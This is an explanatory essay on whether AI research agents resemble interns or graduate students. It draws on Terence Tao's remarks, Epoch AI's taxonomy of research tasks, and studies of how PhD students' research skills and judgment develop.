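# AI research agents compared with junior human researchers

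## What is being claimed when an AI agent is called an intern or a graduate student?

An AI research agent is a language model that can run code, search and use tools over many steps to do research. The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called a scaffold, turns some of that text into commands, feeds the results back and keeps notes between steps, so the system can write a program, run it, read the error message and try again, sometimes for hours. People who work with these systems often compare them to junior researchers, such as interns or early PhD students, who do research under someone else's direction. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", and the physicist Matthew Schwartz has written of an "AI grad student". These phrases usually mean that an agent does assigned work well but needs someone else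 to choose the direction.

Whether it is right to call an AI agent an intern or a graduate student depends on what research consists of and on which of several quite different things the speaker means.

### The stages of AI research

*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that measures progress in AI, tries to list everything that AI researchers do at work. It proposes more than sixty tasks in six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks. O\*NET's own entry for research computer scientists was too vague to help (its first task is to analyse problems involving "computer hardware and software"). A few months later, OpenAI adopted the six phases to classify what its agents do.

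An invented project shows how these stages follow one another. Suppose a team suspects that training a model on shorter worked solutions would make it cheaper to run without making it worse at mathematics. Someone has to decide that this hunch deserves people and computing time ahead of a dozen others. The team then designs the experiment by deciding how short the solutions should be, what to compare the new model with, and which test result would count as "no worse". To build the experiment, the team writes the training code and assembles the data. During the run, somebody watches the training, notices when it goes wrong and restores it. In the analysis, the team looks at the scores and checks whether a small gap is noise and whether the test was fair. Finally, the team communicates the result and recommends continuing or dropping the idea.

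The example involves two kinds of work. *Execution* is building, running, debugging and analysing work whose goal is already set. *Research judgment* is deciding what to study, what evidence would settle it, when to stop and when to change course. *Research taste* is the part of research judgment that picks promising questions and experiments before anyone knows how they will turn out. The team used taste when it backed this hunch. Refusing to believe a suspiciously good score takes judgment but not taste, because the outcome is already known.

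| Phase | What OpenAI lists under it | Mostly | Where the other kind of work enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | what to work on, what to continue, where to allocate | judgment | gathering figures on cost and progress is execution |
| Design | research ideas and engineering specifications | judgment for the ideas | writing a specification for an agreed idea is largely execution |
| Build | code and datasets | execution | noticing that the plan cannot answer the question |
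| Run | training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving | execution | deciding to abandon a run |
| Analyse | experiments, models, deployment, external work | execution for the calculations | deciding what the results establish |
| Communicate | findings, feedback, status, decisions | execution | deciding which claims the evidence supports |

Epoch AI did not itself sort the tasks into execution and judgment, and the line between the two is rough. It faced a related difficulty with tasks that need what it also calls "taste". It divided these more finely because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them. Its example is deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for the later stages of training.

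OpenAI used the six phases to sort the text that coding agents produced for its researchers between January and August 2026. Every category grew. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, technical help and the monitoring of runs then rose notably, and high-level planning stayed a minimal fraction throughout. The small share of planning is only weak evidence that agents are pure executors, because a decision can take one sentence where a program takes a thousand lines, so a count of text would show very little planning even if agents did a good deal of it. OpenAI's statement that people "still set our research priorities" and judge which ideas to pursue is stronger evidence, but it describes who holds the authority at OpenAI and doesn't show how well an agent would write a research agenda if asked.

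The mathematician Terence Tao divides the work a little differently. At a public event in March 2026, which OpenAI published as *Event Replay* (2026), he listed generating problems, generating strategies, selecting among the strategies, executing one, verifying it and communicating the result. He singled out verification because hundreds of machine-generated strategies are useless if nobody can check them. Checking is comparatively easy when the task is to prove a statement already written down, but he thinks only a human expert can give an informed opinion on whether a definition is good or a theory explains something.

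AI research has the same split. Some goals are *measurable targets*, where a fixed metric scores the result and the agent can check its score as it works. Others are *open questions*, where the researcher must decide what would count as an answer. The introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* interview uses an example from astronomy that shows how badly a metric can mislead on open questions. Confirming a correct idea can take decades or even millennia, and in the meantime the better theory may make worse predictions. This happened with Copernicus's theory of circular orbits around the sun, which would have scored poorly if judged by accuracy.

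### Tao's graduate student

The best-known version of the comparison is also Tao's. He is a Fields Medalist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and has tested AI models on mathematics since the first ChatGPT. In September 2024 OpenAI gave him early access to o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. He gave it a hard problem in complex analysis. It needed a lot of hints and prodding to reach a correct and well-written solution, did not come up with the key ideas, and made some real mistakes. Tao wrote on social media that the experience was about like advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent, (static simulation of a) graduate student". He said earlier models had been closer to an actually incompetent one. He guessed that one or two more rounds of improvement, along with tools such as computer algebra packages, might make the system competent, and that it would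 then be significantly useful in research.

Most retellings omit the bracketed words "static" and "simulation", which are important to the comparison. "Simulation" means that the system resembles a student in some outward respects, and "static" means that it does not develop, whereas a human student learns. OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026) also omits these words and keeps only the comparison to a mediocre graduate student.

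Not every early retelling is at fault, though. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) copied the sentence onto his weblog on 15 September 2024 without the words, and a forum user called jsomae also left them out when copying it that month. These independent copies suggest that Tao's first version lacked the phrase and that he added it afterwards. The brackets also look like an insertion. If so, people were already repeating the sentence before Tao qualified it.

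In a follow-up to his comparison of o1 with a graduate student, Tao apologised for giving the impression that human students can be ranked on a single fixed scale of competence. He wrote that contributing to an existing research project is only one part of graduate study, and a relatively minor one. A student who is weak at assigned technical work but strong in creativity, curiosity, independence or exposition can end up the more successful mathematician. The next month he narrowed the comparison further in an interview with The Atlantic, which the UCLA Faculty Association reposted in *Tao on AI* (2024). He said the wording "got misinterpreted". He had never meant that o1 equals a graduate student in every respect, and had been thinking of research assistants, who take over the tedious steps of a project once somebody has the idea.

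Tao's account of one session in that interview is more informative than the slogan. He gave o1 a problem he already knew how to solve and tried to steer it. It ignored his first hint and tried something else, which failed. When he pointed this out, it apologised, followed his instructions reasonably well, then got stuck and needed correcting again. It could do all the routine steps but found none of the clever ones. The session was a conversation, not a test of an agent working alone for hours, and Tao offered his account only as one mathematician's impression of one model.

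By March 2026 he was much more positive. At the same event, according to OpenAI, he called current models "ready for primetime" in mathematics and theoretical physics because they now save more time than they waste. He was using them to search the literature, write code, draw plots, do long routine calculations and find out quickly whether an idea fails, which let him try "crazier things". But he had "not yet found it to be useful at the deepest level", when he works on a problem with pen and paper or with a colleague. OpenAI's summary is that he finds the models useful assistants but not peers.

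OpenAI has an obvious interest in this verdict. It reported the remarks and organised the event with UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, according to the institute's programme, *Accelerating Math and Theoretical Physics with AI* (2026). The account still seems fair, because OpenAI printed Tao's reservations along with his praise, and Tao said something similar to an outlet with no stake in the matter. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), he called 2025 the year when AI "really started being useful for many different tasks".

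Even the more favorable comparison, to a "mediocre graduate student", was soon out of date, at least as a statement about ability. Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math* reports that in July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, just after ChatGPT had solved two other major open problems. Any one of these results would have greatly helped a young mathematician get a permanent job. But someone else had posed each problem, so the work was mostly execution in the sense used here, however hard it was. After the disproof, mathematicians also gathered on a blog to work out why the conjecture fails, which was not clear from the counterexample alone.

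### Level, profile and growth

People who call an agent a graduate student may be making any of three claims, and they usually do not say which. The *level claim* is that the agent is about as capable as a junior researcher. The *profile claim* is that it has the same strengths and weaknesses as a junior researcher. The *growth claim* is that its judgment will mature as a junior researcher's does.

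Tao's corrected remark makes only the level claim, and only for the task of being talked through a hard problem. He rejects the other two claims in his follow-up and the Atlantic interview. The slogan that circulated omits these limits, and readers who see "graduate student" will tend to assume all three claims, because the three qualities occur together in human students.

In software they need not. Three imaginary agents show this:

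- **Only the level claim holds.** An agent completes about as many of a laboratory's assigned tasks as a first-year student would. But it writes flawless code and then reports an impossible accuracy figure without a second look, where a student would do roughly the reverse. After a year of corrections it still does so.
- **Only the profile claim holds.** An agent codes better than the laboratory's senior engineers and chooses experiments about as well as an experienced postdoctoral researcher. It is far above any intern, yet it has an intern's shape, with execution ahead of judgment. Nothing that it works on changes it.
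- **Only the growth claim holds.** An agent cannot run an experiment at all, so it is useless as an intern, but it proposes ideas, which are the one thing interns are usually worst at. Its supervisor explains each rejection, and its proposals get steadily better from month to month.

Tests of real systems already show the difference between level and profile. In November 2026, Epoch AI (2026) tested six models on real tasks from its own office. They included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its capabilities index, which combines many test scores into one number. None of the six met the standard that Epoch AI sets for an employee. That standard may well be higher than anyone would ask of an intern, so the result does not place the models below junior researchers. But it shows that even a broad measure of level does not establish whether a system can do a particular job.

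The claim that agents grow is also ambiguous. A student grows by learning while remaining the same person. People who say that agents are growing often mean that this year's model is better than last year's, which is more like a laboratory hiring a stronger intern every few months. A deployed model's internal parameters, or weights, normally stay fixed as it works. The two meanings are easy to confuse, as *Early-stage mathematicians in the age of AI* (2026) shows. In this essay, a working mathematician judges that current models can do the work of an undergraduate summer research project and some work at the level of a first- or second-year graduate student. In the next sentence, he offers what he calls a naive expectation for 2030, which moves from the level of current models to a forecast about future products. The comparison with students makes that forecast sound natural, because students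 do finish their degrees, but it doesn't support it.

### Why it matters which claim is meant

A supervisor who is deciding what to hand over needs the level claim. OpenAI makes this kind of claim when it defines its intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A job title describes level only roughly, because interns differ and no agent is equally good at everything. Epoch AI's list is more precise because it rates each task separately, from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. At 3, the AI does large pieces under close direction and a person combines them. At 4, it does most of the task from a high-level request, and a person supervises and approves. Epoch AI acknowledges that its ratings are quite subjective. Still,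 a team leader would learn far more from "4 for monitoring runs, 1 for choosing them" (made-up ratings) than from "intern".

The profile claim matters most for deciding what to check, and if it is false, the harm is easy to miss. Supervisors judge students' work by habits that mostly serve them well. A student who writes a clear and confident proof usually understands it, and one who doesn't will usually hesitate somewhere. According to OpenAI's account, Tao warns that AI can produce polished arguments that hide the weak step. A supervisor who checks less carefully when the prose is good could then miss that step.

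Comparing an AI to a student can also mislead a supervisor about how to set goals. Tao pointed out at the March event that mathematicians could always set vague goals, because a person trying to solve a problem also fails in instructive ways, finds examples and makes connections with other work, and much of the value lies in these by-products. An AI that meets the stated goal exactly may deliver only the proof. A supervisor who treats it like a student would not think to ask for the rest, having never had to ask a student for it.

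Forecasts rely on the growth claim, often without stating it. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said in October 2025 that the company planned to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. These labels make the step from intern to researcher seem to need only time and experience, but in a human career the two jobs differ mostly in research judgment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, described progress at the March event as models working on their own for longer, from minutes a year earlier towards days. That is a trend in execution, and it could continue for years while models' choice of what to work on improved slowly or not at all. Judgment could also improve as tasks get longer, since an agent that works alone for a week has to make many decisions that a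 person would otherwise have made for it.

Epoch AI cautions that future systems may make progress in ways that look nothing like human research, and a list of human tasks would then miss what was happening. This caution applies to all such forecasts, and a human career ladder would have the same problem.

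## What can junior human researchers do, and in what order do their skills grow?

New graduate students learn to explain why a question matters before they learn to analyse data well, and many improve little over several years of a PhD. Psychologists and education researchers found this by scoring students' writing and experimental designs. The comparison of agents with interns relies on the assumption that human juniors execute well and lack only direction, and the parts of it that these studies tested held up poorly.

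### Supervisors' impressions and students' work

Most comparisons between agents and students rest on a supervisor's impression, as Tao's did. Such a comparison can go wrong if the supervisor misjudges either the agent or the student.

Feldon, Maher and colleagues (2014), in *Faculty mentors’, graduate students’, and performance-based assessments of students’ research skill development*, studied how well mentors know their students' skills. They compared what science and engineering students and their faculty mentors thought of the students' developing skills with independent ratings of the students' research proposals. In most cases, the student and the mentor named different strengths and weaknesses.

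*Detecting threshold concepts through Bayesian knowledge tracing* (Kang, Baker and colleagues, 2022) cites this study and three others for the claim that supervisors' reports and students' own reports rarely agree with each other or with independently scored work. Feldon co-authored both papers, so this support is not fully independent, although other teams carried out the other three studies. Undergraduates also seem to overestimate their skills. In *Mentor and Undergraduate Student Comparisons of Students' Research Skills*, they rated their own abilities higher than their faculty mentors did.

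The mentors may still be right. A proposal is a single document, whereas a supervisor may have watched the student for months, including on days when an experiment failed, so the two kinds of assessment may reflect different things. But saying that an agent works "like a second-year student" relies on beliefs about second-year students, which are less reliable than they feel. A supervisor who is wrong about which skills those students have will also be wrong about the agent's skills, however carefully they have watched the agent.

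### Which skills come first

*A call for performance-based data in the study of STEM graduate education* (Feldon, Maher and Timmerman, 2010) argued that research on doctoral training relied too heavily on what students and instructors report. *Performance-based assessment of graduate student research skills* (Timmerman, Feldon and colleagues, 2013) provided the kind of data the earlier paper had called for, from 100 graduate students in science, engineering and mathematics, mostly in the first two years of a master's degree or doctorate. Each student wrote a research proposal on a topic of their choice in the autumn and submitted it again in the spring, after a year of graduate study.

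At least two raters scored each proposal without knowing who had written it or how much experience the writer had. They rated it on ten criteria, each from 0 to 3, where 0 meant no evidence of the skill, 1 novice, 2 intermediate and 3 proficient. The team split the students into two nearly equal groups, according to whether they had more than two semesters of research experience when the study began. It could then compare the two groups' autumn scores and see how each student's scores changed by spring.

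In the autumn, the less experienced students did not average above novice level on any criterion. The more experienced students averaged intermediate level on only two: using the published literature and setting the project in context, which includes showing why the question is important in the field. They also scored higher than the less experienced students on stating testable hypotheses and presenting data. Over the year, the less experienced group improved in literature, context and hypotheses, and finished about where the more experienced group had begun. The more experienced group made no significant gains in any of the three.

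Both groups improved at data analysis, but their scores for it tended to lag behind their scores for other skills. Only the more experienced group got better at basing conclusions on data. Neither group improved much at choosing data that would answer their question, presenting data, or considering alternative explanations and the limits of their own study. Timmerman and colleagues infer that students acquire these skills later in their studies, though they did not follow any students long enough to observe this. Scores for experimental design and for controls and replication also did not rise significantly, although design scores often started higher than the others.

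This order does not match the division between execution and research judgment. Students made early gains in explaining why a question matters and framing a hypothesis, which are mostly judgment. They improved more slowly at data analysis, much of which is execution. They barely improved at choosing which evidence would settle a question or noticing that something else could explain a result, which are also judgment. Their judgment and their ability to execute were both incomplete.

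There are reasons not to lean too hard on these results:

- **The hypothesis score is narrow.** It rewarded a hypothesis that was clear, plausible and testable. A dull question could do well, so the score does not measure research taste.
- **Most students were writing about data they did not yet have.** They had to describe the results they expected, which may have lowered their scores for analysis and conclusions. Timmerman and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much this mattered. Part of the apparent delay in learning to analyse data could come from the kind of document.
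- **Some of the gains are statistically weak.** Testing ten skills in each of two groups makes twenty comparisons, and about one in twenty will look significant by chance. The gain in basing conclusions on data only just passed the usual threshold (p = .047).

There is stronger evidence for the early gains in literature and context, which both the autumn comparison between the groups and the improvement over the year support.

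### Why good students can struggle with research

Doing well in courses does not guarantee that a student can do research. Kang and colleagues cite Barbara Lovitts, who studied doctoral education, for the view that a main aim of the doctorate is to turn novices in a discipline into independent researchers. Citing her again, they say that students in many disciplines commonly struggle to use the research literature critically and constructively. Courses give students limited practice at working independently or using the literature this way, because they usually supply the question, the method and the reading list, and somebody already knows the answer.

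*The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) shows how large the gap can be. Schunn and Anderson gave the same research problem to ten psychology professors and 30 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Four of the professors studied memory. The other six were social and developmental psychologists who were experienced in running experiments but had done little or no research on memory. The undergraduates had taken six or seven science courses on average, but none had taken one in psychology research methods.

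The participants had to find out which of two theories, if either, explained the spacing effect, which is that people remember things better when they spread out their practice. According to one theory, memories attach to the surroundings in which people form them, and spaced practice ties a memory to more varied surroundings. According to the other, the mind uses the gap between repetitions to estimate how long it will need to keep something, so people quickly forget items that recur quickly.

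Participants designed their experiments on a computer by setting six variables, such as the number of repetitions, the time between them and the delay before the test. They predicted the results, saw simulated results in a table and could then design another experiment. They had up to 40 minutes.

All ten professors mentioned the theories while designing their first experiment. Schunn and Anderson divided the undergraduates by their scores on the mathematics part of the SAT, a university admissions test. Among the higher scorers, 64% mentioned the theories while designing at least one experiment, compared with 6% of the lower scorers. Undergraduates who never mentioned the theories tended to start by varying the number of repetitions, which had little to do with either theory but was the variable at the top left of the screen.

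The undergraduates also had trouble learning from their results. They could usually tell whether a single variable made a difference, and their accuracy (78% in the stronger group and 73% in the weaker one) was not reliably below that of the professors. They did much worse with interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on another, and showed no ability to detect real ones after Schunn and Anderson corrected for false reports. Over a third of them also defended a conclusion about at least one theory using only personal opinion or experience, which none of the professors did.

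This is hard to reconcile with the idea that juniors lack only direction, because Schunn and Anderson's instructions stated the goal, described both theories and asked for experiments that would decide between them. The computer also built and ran each experiment. Many undergraduates did not understand how an experiment bears on the question it is supposed to answer. For such a student, getting a well-chosen question from a supervisor would not be enough to produce a good experiment.

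Intelligence alone did not explain the professors' advantage either. Across the ten general skills that Schunn and Anderson combined, the stronger undergraduates did very slightly better than the weaker ones, and both groups were far below the professors. The six professors from outside memory research did as well on these skills as the four specialists, so people acquire abilities that carry over from one research area to a neighbouring one. But these abilities were not enough to solve the problem. All four specialists correctly rejected the first theory, and far fewer of the other participants did. The specialists also knew which values to test. For example, they chose gaps between study sessions in the same range as the delay before the test, where one theory made a distinctive prediction.

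Schunn and Anderson relaxed their statistical threshold because the sample of professors was very small, so the finer comparisons between the two kinds of professor are tentative. The study also included no graduate students, so it shows the difference between the two ends of a career but not when the skills develop. Schunn and Anderson describe an earlier study in which Jan Maarten Schraagen asked psychology professors, graduate students and undergraduates to design a study of what people taste when they drink Coca-Cola. The professors worked more systematically than either group of students, so some of the skill of designing experiments seems to develop after the start of graduate school. Professors from outside the field of taste produced logical designs, but many of them would not have worked for practical reasons.

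Neither study tested whether anyone could choose a good question. Schunn and Anderson note that their task did not include developing research questions or proposing theories.

### Whether students keep improving

Feldon, Litson and colleagues (2019), in *Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development*, followed students for much longer. They recruited 336 people who began PhDs in the biological sciences at 53 American universities in 2014. Each year for four years, the students submitted something they had written alone, such as a draft paper, an examination or a dissertation proposal. Two raters who did not know the writers' identities scored it on twelve skills, from 0 to 3.25. The skills were similar to those on Timmerman and colleagues' list, with separate scores for identifying alternative explanations, identifying limitations and discussing implications.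 The team analysed 297 students, excluding those with too little data.

The students' scores followed four broad paths:

| Path over four years | Share of students |
|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 35% |
| Decline, then improvement | 13% |
| Low and flat | 25% |
| Decline | 26% |

About half the students showed no overall improvement in their scored writing during the first four years of a PhD. The growth claim depends on junior researchers' judgment maturing, which on this evidence is true of some students much more than others.

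The finding may be too pessimistic. The students submitted different kinds of documents in different years, and a hurried draft of a paper could easily score below a careful examination answer. Many scores were also missing, from 31% in the first year to 57% in the fourth. The gaps looked random in a statistical test, but they were large. Feldon and colleagues also say they did not measure laboratory technique, so the scores would not show it if a student became much better at running experiments but no better at writing about them.

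Education researchers explain long periods without progress through *threshold concepts*, ideas that are hard to grasp but change how a person sees the whole subject once they do. Kang and colleagues describe students' wider progress as stalled until they cross such a threshold. In interviews that they cite, biology students and researchers described three stages in learning to read scientific papers. At first they believed whatever was published, then they became so critical that it got in the way of understanding the field, and only later could they weigh a paper fairly. Someone who scored them in the middle stage might have concluded that they were getting worse.

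Feldon and colleagues also looked at whether students tend to be good at some skills and bad at others. They used a statistical method that groups people with similar patterns of scores, and found a high, a medium and a low group in each year. The groups differed mainly in level, so students who were better than their peers at using the literature were generally also better at analysing data and drawing conclusions. The gap between the groups widened over the four years, as the low group's average score rose by about 0.1 and the high group's by about 0.5.

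The two rubric studies can both be right, even though Timmerman and colleagues found that skills grow at different times. Students can share the same uneven pattern, with literature ahead of analysis, while some are better than others at everything. The scores for different skills may also be similar partly because the same raters gave all twelve scores to the same document, and a good first impression could have raised several of them.

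If the pattern is real, it explains why a supervisor can often judge a student from a small sample of work, without testing each skill separately. A student who writes an excellent literature review is probably above average at interpreting results too. A supervisor can safely judge an agent this way only if its skills also rise and fall together, which is part of the profile claim.

Students had about four times the odds of being on the steadily improving path if their laboratory's postdocs (researchers who have finished a PhD and work in someone else's laboratory) took an active part in laboratory discussions. This is not quite the same as being "4.20 times as likely", as the paper puts it. If a student without active postdocs had a 25% chance of steady improvement, 4.2 times the odds would mean a chance of about 58%, or a little over twice as likely. The estimate is also rough, with a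 plausible range from 1.6 to 11 times the odds. Measures of what faculty supervisors did failed to predict which path students followed.

Feldon and colleagues did not assign students to these laboratories, so active postdocs may be a sign of a good laboratory rather than the cause of the improvement. The result is still surprising, and it matters for comparisons with agents because the people who liken an agent to a graduate student are often professors, who may not know best how students learn. In a study of biomedical Ph.D. students at two elite universities in the United Kingdom and the United States, 26 of 32 students said they got the technical knowledge for their experiments mainly from postdocs or more senior students.

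### The profile of a junior researcher

No study here scored how well junior researchers build equipment, write code or keep an experiment running, which is much of what people mean when they say that interns execute well. No study scored how well they choose questions either. The only evidence on these skills is what people report. In interviews and surveys that Kang and colleagues summarise, experienced supervisors named six hurdles that doctoral students have to clear, including making an original contribution to knowledge. That matches the common belief that juniors find it hard to choose a direction, but such impressions often differ from the results when work is scored.

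The familiar picture could therefore still be right about hands-on work and taste, but it is wrong about much of the skills in between. Junior researchers need help analysing results and deciding what they establish, even when somebody else has chosen the question. An agent that analysed data expertly but could not explain why its question mattered would have roughly the opposite profile to the one Timmerman and colleagues measured.

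In the table below, "measured" means that researchers scored students' work or their performance on a task, and "reported" means that supervisors or students described it.

| Skill | What happens in junior researchers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Using the literature and explaining why a question matters | Grows early; the strongest area among students with some research experience | Measured, by Timmerman and colleagues |
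| Stating a testable hypothesis | Grows early, then levels off | Measured, by Timmerman and colleagues |
| Designing an experiment | Often ahead of other skills in proposals, but no clear gain over a year; undergraduates often choose poor values to test | Measured, by Timmerman and colleagues and Schunn and Anderson |
| Controls and replication | No clear gain over a year; biology students describe controls as a hurdle | Measured for the gain; reported for the hurdle |
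| Choosing data that would answer the question | Little or no gain over a year | Measured, by Timmerman and colleagues |
| Connecting an experiment to the theory it tests | Missing in many undergraduates, present in all ten professors | Measured in a simulation, by Schunn and Anderson |
| Analysing data | Lags behind other skills but improves with or without earlier experience | Measured, by Timmerman and colleagues |
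| Drawing conclusions from data | Improves only in students with more experience | Measured, but the gain is statistically weak |
| Seeing alternative explanations and limitations | Little or no gain over a year | Measured, by Timmerman and colleagues |
| Presenting data | Better in students with more experience, but little gain over a year | Measured, by Timmerman and colleagues |
| Laboratory technique | Students say they learn it mainly from postdocs and senior students | Reported |
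| Choosing an original question | Supervisors name originality as a hurdle during the doctorate | Reported |

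## How do people acquire research judgment, and does it keep improving?

People acquire research judgment by making many decisions whose results they soon see, and by working beside someone more experienced. This prepares them well for choices within an experiment but less well for choosing what to study, because a researcher finishes few projects and may wait ten years to learn whether one mattered. Researchers have found little sign that judgment improves steadily with seniority, but they relied on forecasts and citation counts, which capture only part of it.

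The studies of PhD students lasted four years at most and did not score how students chose research questions, so most of the evidence on whether research judgment keeps improving comes from psychological studies of experts and records of scientific careers.

### Judgment as recognition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) explains how experts come to make good decisions quickly. The account deserves extra weight because Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which people's intuitions failed, while Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose intuitions worked.

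Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that chess grandmasters quickly picked out the most promising moves, which mediocre players often did not even consider. William Chase and Herbert Simon later estimated that a master recognises 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight and that strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn them. Simon concluded that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A player notices something familiar in the position and recalls stored knowledge that includes a good move.

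Klein and two colleagues found something similar among firefighting commanders. Under pressure, most commanders thought of only one plan, although the researchers had expected them to compare two. They recognised the kind of fire they were facing, thought of a plan that suited it, and imagined carrying it out in that building. They used the plan if it seemed to work, changed it if it had a flaw, and went on to the next most plausible plan if they could not easily change it.

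Experimenters probably work in much the same way. A specialist who has seen many memory experiments can find settings worth trying without working through every combination. This may be why the specialists in Schunn and Anderson's study knew which values to test.

Practice does not bring everyone to the same level. Kahneman and Klein point out that the chess champions Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find themselves, though they could see the idea was right once someone led them through it. They explain creative intuition the same way, as finding valid patterns in memory, which some people do much better than others. In their example, few people can name the word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. If research taste is similar, more researchers can recognise a good question than can come up with one.

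### When experience produces good judgment

Kahneman and Klein say that experience produces skill only when two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that some cues reliably go with some outcomes, which they call *validity*. The person must also have a real chance to learn those cues, through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making exists but appears only under specifiable conditions.

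An environment can be valid and still be very uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but better bets win more often, so players can learn to find them. Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-range political forecasting, by contrast, is impossible, however clever the forecaster. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied experts' long-term forecasts for about fifteen years and found that the experts did no better than people who simply read newspapers. Research is probably somewhere between poker and political forecasting. Most projects disappoint, but few scientists would say that all ideas are equally likely to succeed.

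In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed professions whose experienced members perform well and professions whose experienced members perform poorly. Physicists, mathematicians and astronomers were on the first list, and clinical psychologists, personnel selectors and college admissions officers were on the second. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both because they were expert at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the usual case. Physicists' place on the first list therefore doesn't show that they have good research judgment. A physicist could be excellent at spotting a faulty measurement and no better than chance at predicting which branch of physics will be exciting in ten years.

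They also describe how skill in one part of a job can make a person overconfident about the rest. Financial and intelligence analysts get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments but very little on long-term ones, where it comes late and is hard to interpret, yet they may feel equally sure of both. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he could tell who would do well. Figures from the officer school showed that his assessments had almost no value, but he remained just as convinced about each new candidate.

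One of the studies Kahneman and Klein describe tested a research decision directly. In 1969 Amos Tversky and Kahneman asked sophisticated methodologists and statisticians, including two who had written statistics textbooks, how many participants they would use in various psychological experiments. The respondents knew how to calculate the answer, but when they relied on intuition instead, they reached wrong conclusions and made poor choices. This is probably because an experiment with too few participants may produce a striking but false result, or no result at all, and neither looks like a mistake about sample size.

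The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments with misleading feedback *wicked*. His best example is an early twentieth-century physician who often suspected that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, then went on to the next bed without washing his hands. His predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease.

Choosing research projects can be wicked in the same way. A laboratory head who likes an idea will probably give it the best student and the most equipment, which makes it more likely to succeed. She also rarely finds out what would have happened to the ideas she turned down. As the case of Copernicus showed, the first results can count against a theory that turns out to be better.

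### How much feedback a PhD student gets

A rough count shows which parts of research judgment a student has a chance to learn from experience. The figures below are invented for illustration and describe a student who works 45 weeks a year for five years in a field with quick experiments, such as machine learning.

| What the student has to judge | Cases settled in five years | Typical wait | How good the feedback is |
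|---|---|---|---|
| Will this small experiment or change work? | 450 (two a week) | Days | Usually clear |
| Will my own project succeed? | 5 (one a year) | A year | Depends on luck and execution as well as the choice of project |
| Will a colleague's project succeed? | 40 (eight colleagues, one project each a year) | A year | Second-hand and incomplete |
| Did this published idea work? | 900 (four papers a week) | None | Clear, but failures seldom reach print |
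| Did my question matter to the field? | 0 | Ten years or so | Not yet available |

A student who has to keep cells or animals alive might complete one small experiment a month, or about 60 over a five-year doctorate.

These numbers are all far below the tens of thousands of patterns that a chess master knows, but Kahneman and Klein note that most skills need much less practice than chess, and that a child learns to tell dogs from cats without seeing thousands of them. Several hundred quick, clear results are probably enough to learn when a training run looks wrong or which control an experiment needs.

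Five projects are too few for students or their supervisor to tell from the record who chooses projects better, even when the difference is large. Suppose one student chooses well enough that 60% of her projects succeed, and another chooses badly enough that only 30% of his do. After five projects each, there is still about a one in four chance that he has had at least as many successes as she has. Across 450 small experiments, the same difference in success rates would be obvious.

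A student in a busy laboratory may learn more about choosing projects from the forty she watches colleagues do than from the five she does herself. But she sees those forty from outside, and often hears why one failed only after people have agreed on an explanation. Reading papers is less useful for this than it seems, because few of them describe ideas that failed.

People can also learn from imagined cases. Kahneman and Klein say that fire commanders have probably imagined many more fires than they have fought. For project teams, they recommend a similar exercise, which Klein calls the *premortem*. The team describes its plan, imagines that the project has been a disaster, and takes two minutes to write down every reason why. People can produce more criticisms when they are told that the outcome is certain. But a premortem relies on the team's existing judgment, so a team of beginners will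 miss causes of failure they don't know about.

### What apprentices learn from mentors

A good supervisor partly solves the problem of slow feedback. A student may have to wait a year to find out whether her idea works, but a supervisor can tell her the same afternoon that three groups have tried it and why they gave up. This lets her learn from other people's experience. The drawback is that she learns the supervisor's taste, which the supervisor acquired under the same poor conditions.

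Much of what a supervisor knows is *tacit knowledge*, know-how that people pass on by working together and cannot fully write down. The clearest example in Kahneman and Klein's paper is of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first could not say how. Researchers questioned them closely about particular cases and found a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a trainee who relied on what she knew about adults would have misread them. After confirming the cues with nurses at another hospital, the researchers turned them into a training programme for new nurses.

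"Tacit" knowledge is therefore often knowledge that nobody has yet made the effort to write down. The nurses' knowledge was unusually easy to extract, however, because it was about visible signs in one kind of patient and a blood test soon showed who was right, whereas no such test exists for whether a research question is good.

Brian Uzzi, Yifang Ma and Satyam Mukherjee looked for the effects of this kind of learning in scientific careers. They used databases of who supervised whom to compare the protégés of future prizewinners with similar protégés of other scientists. The prizewinners' protégés were two to four times as likely to win prizes themselves, enter the National Academy of Sciences or become stars in their fields. The most successful protégés worked on original topics and wrote only a small fraction of their papers with their mentors.

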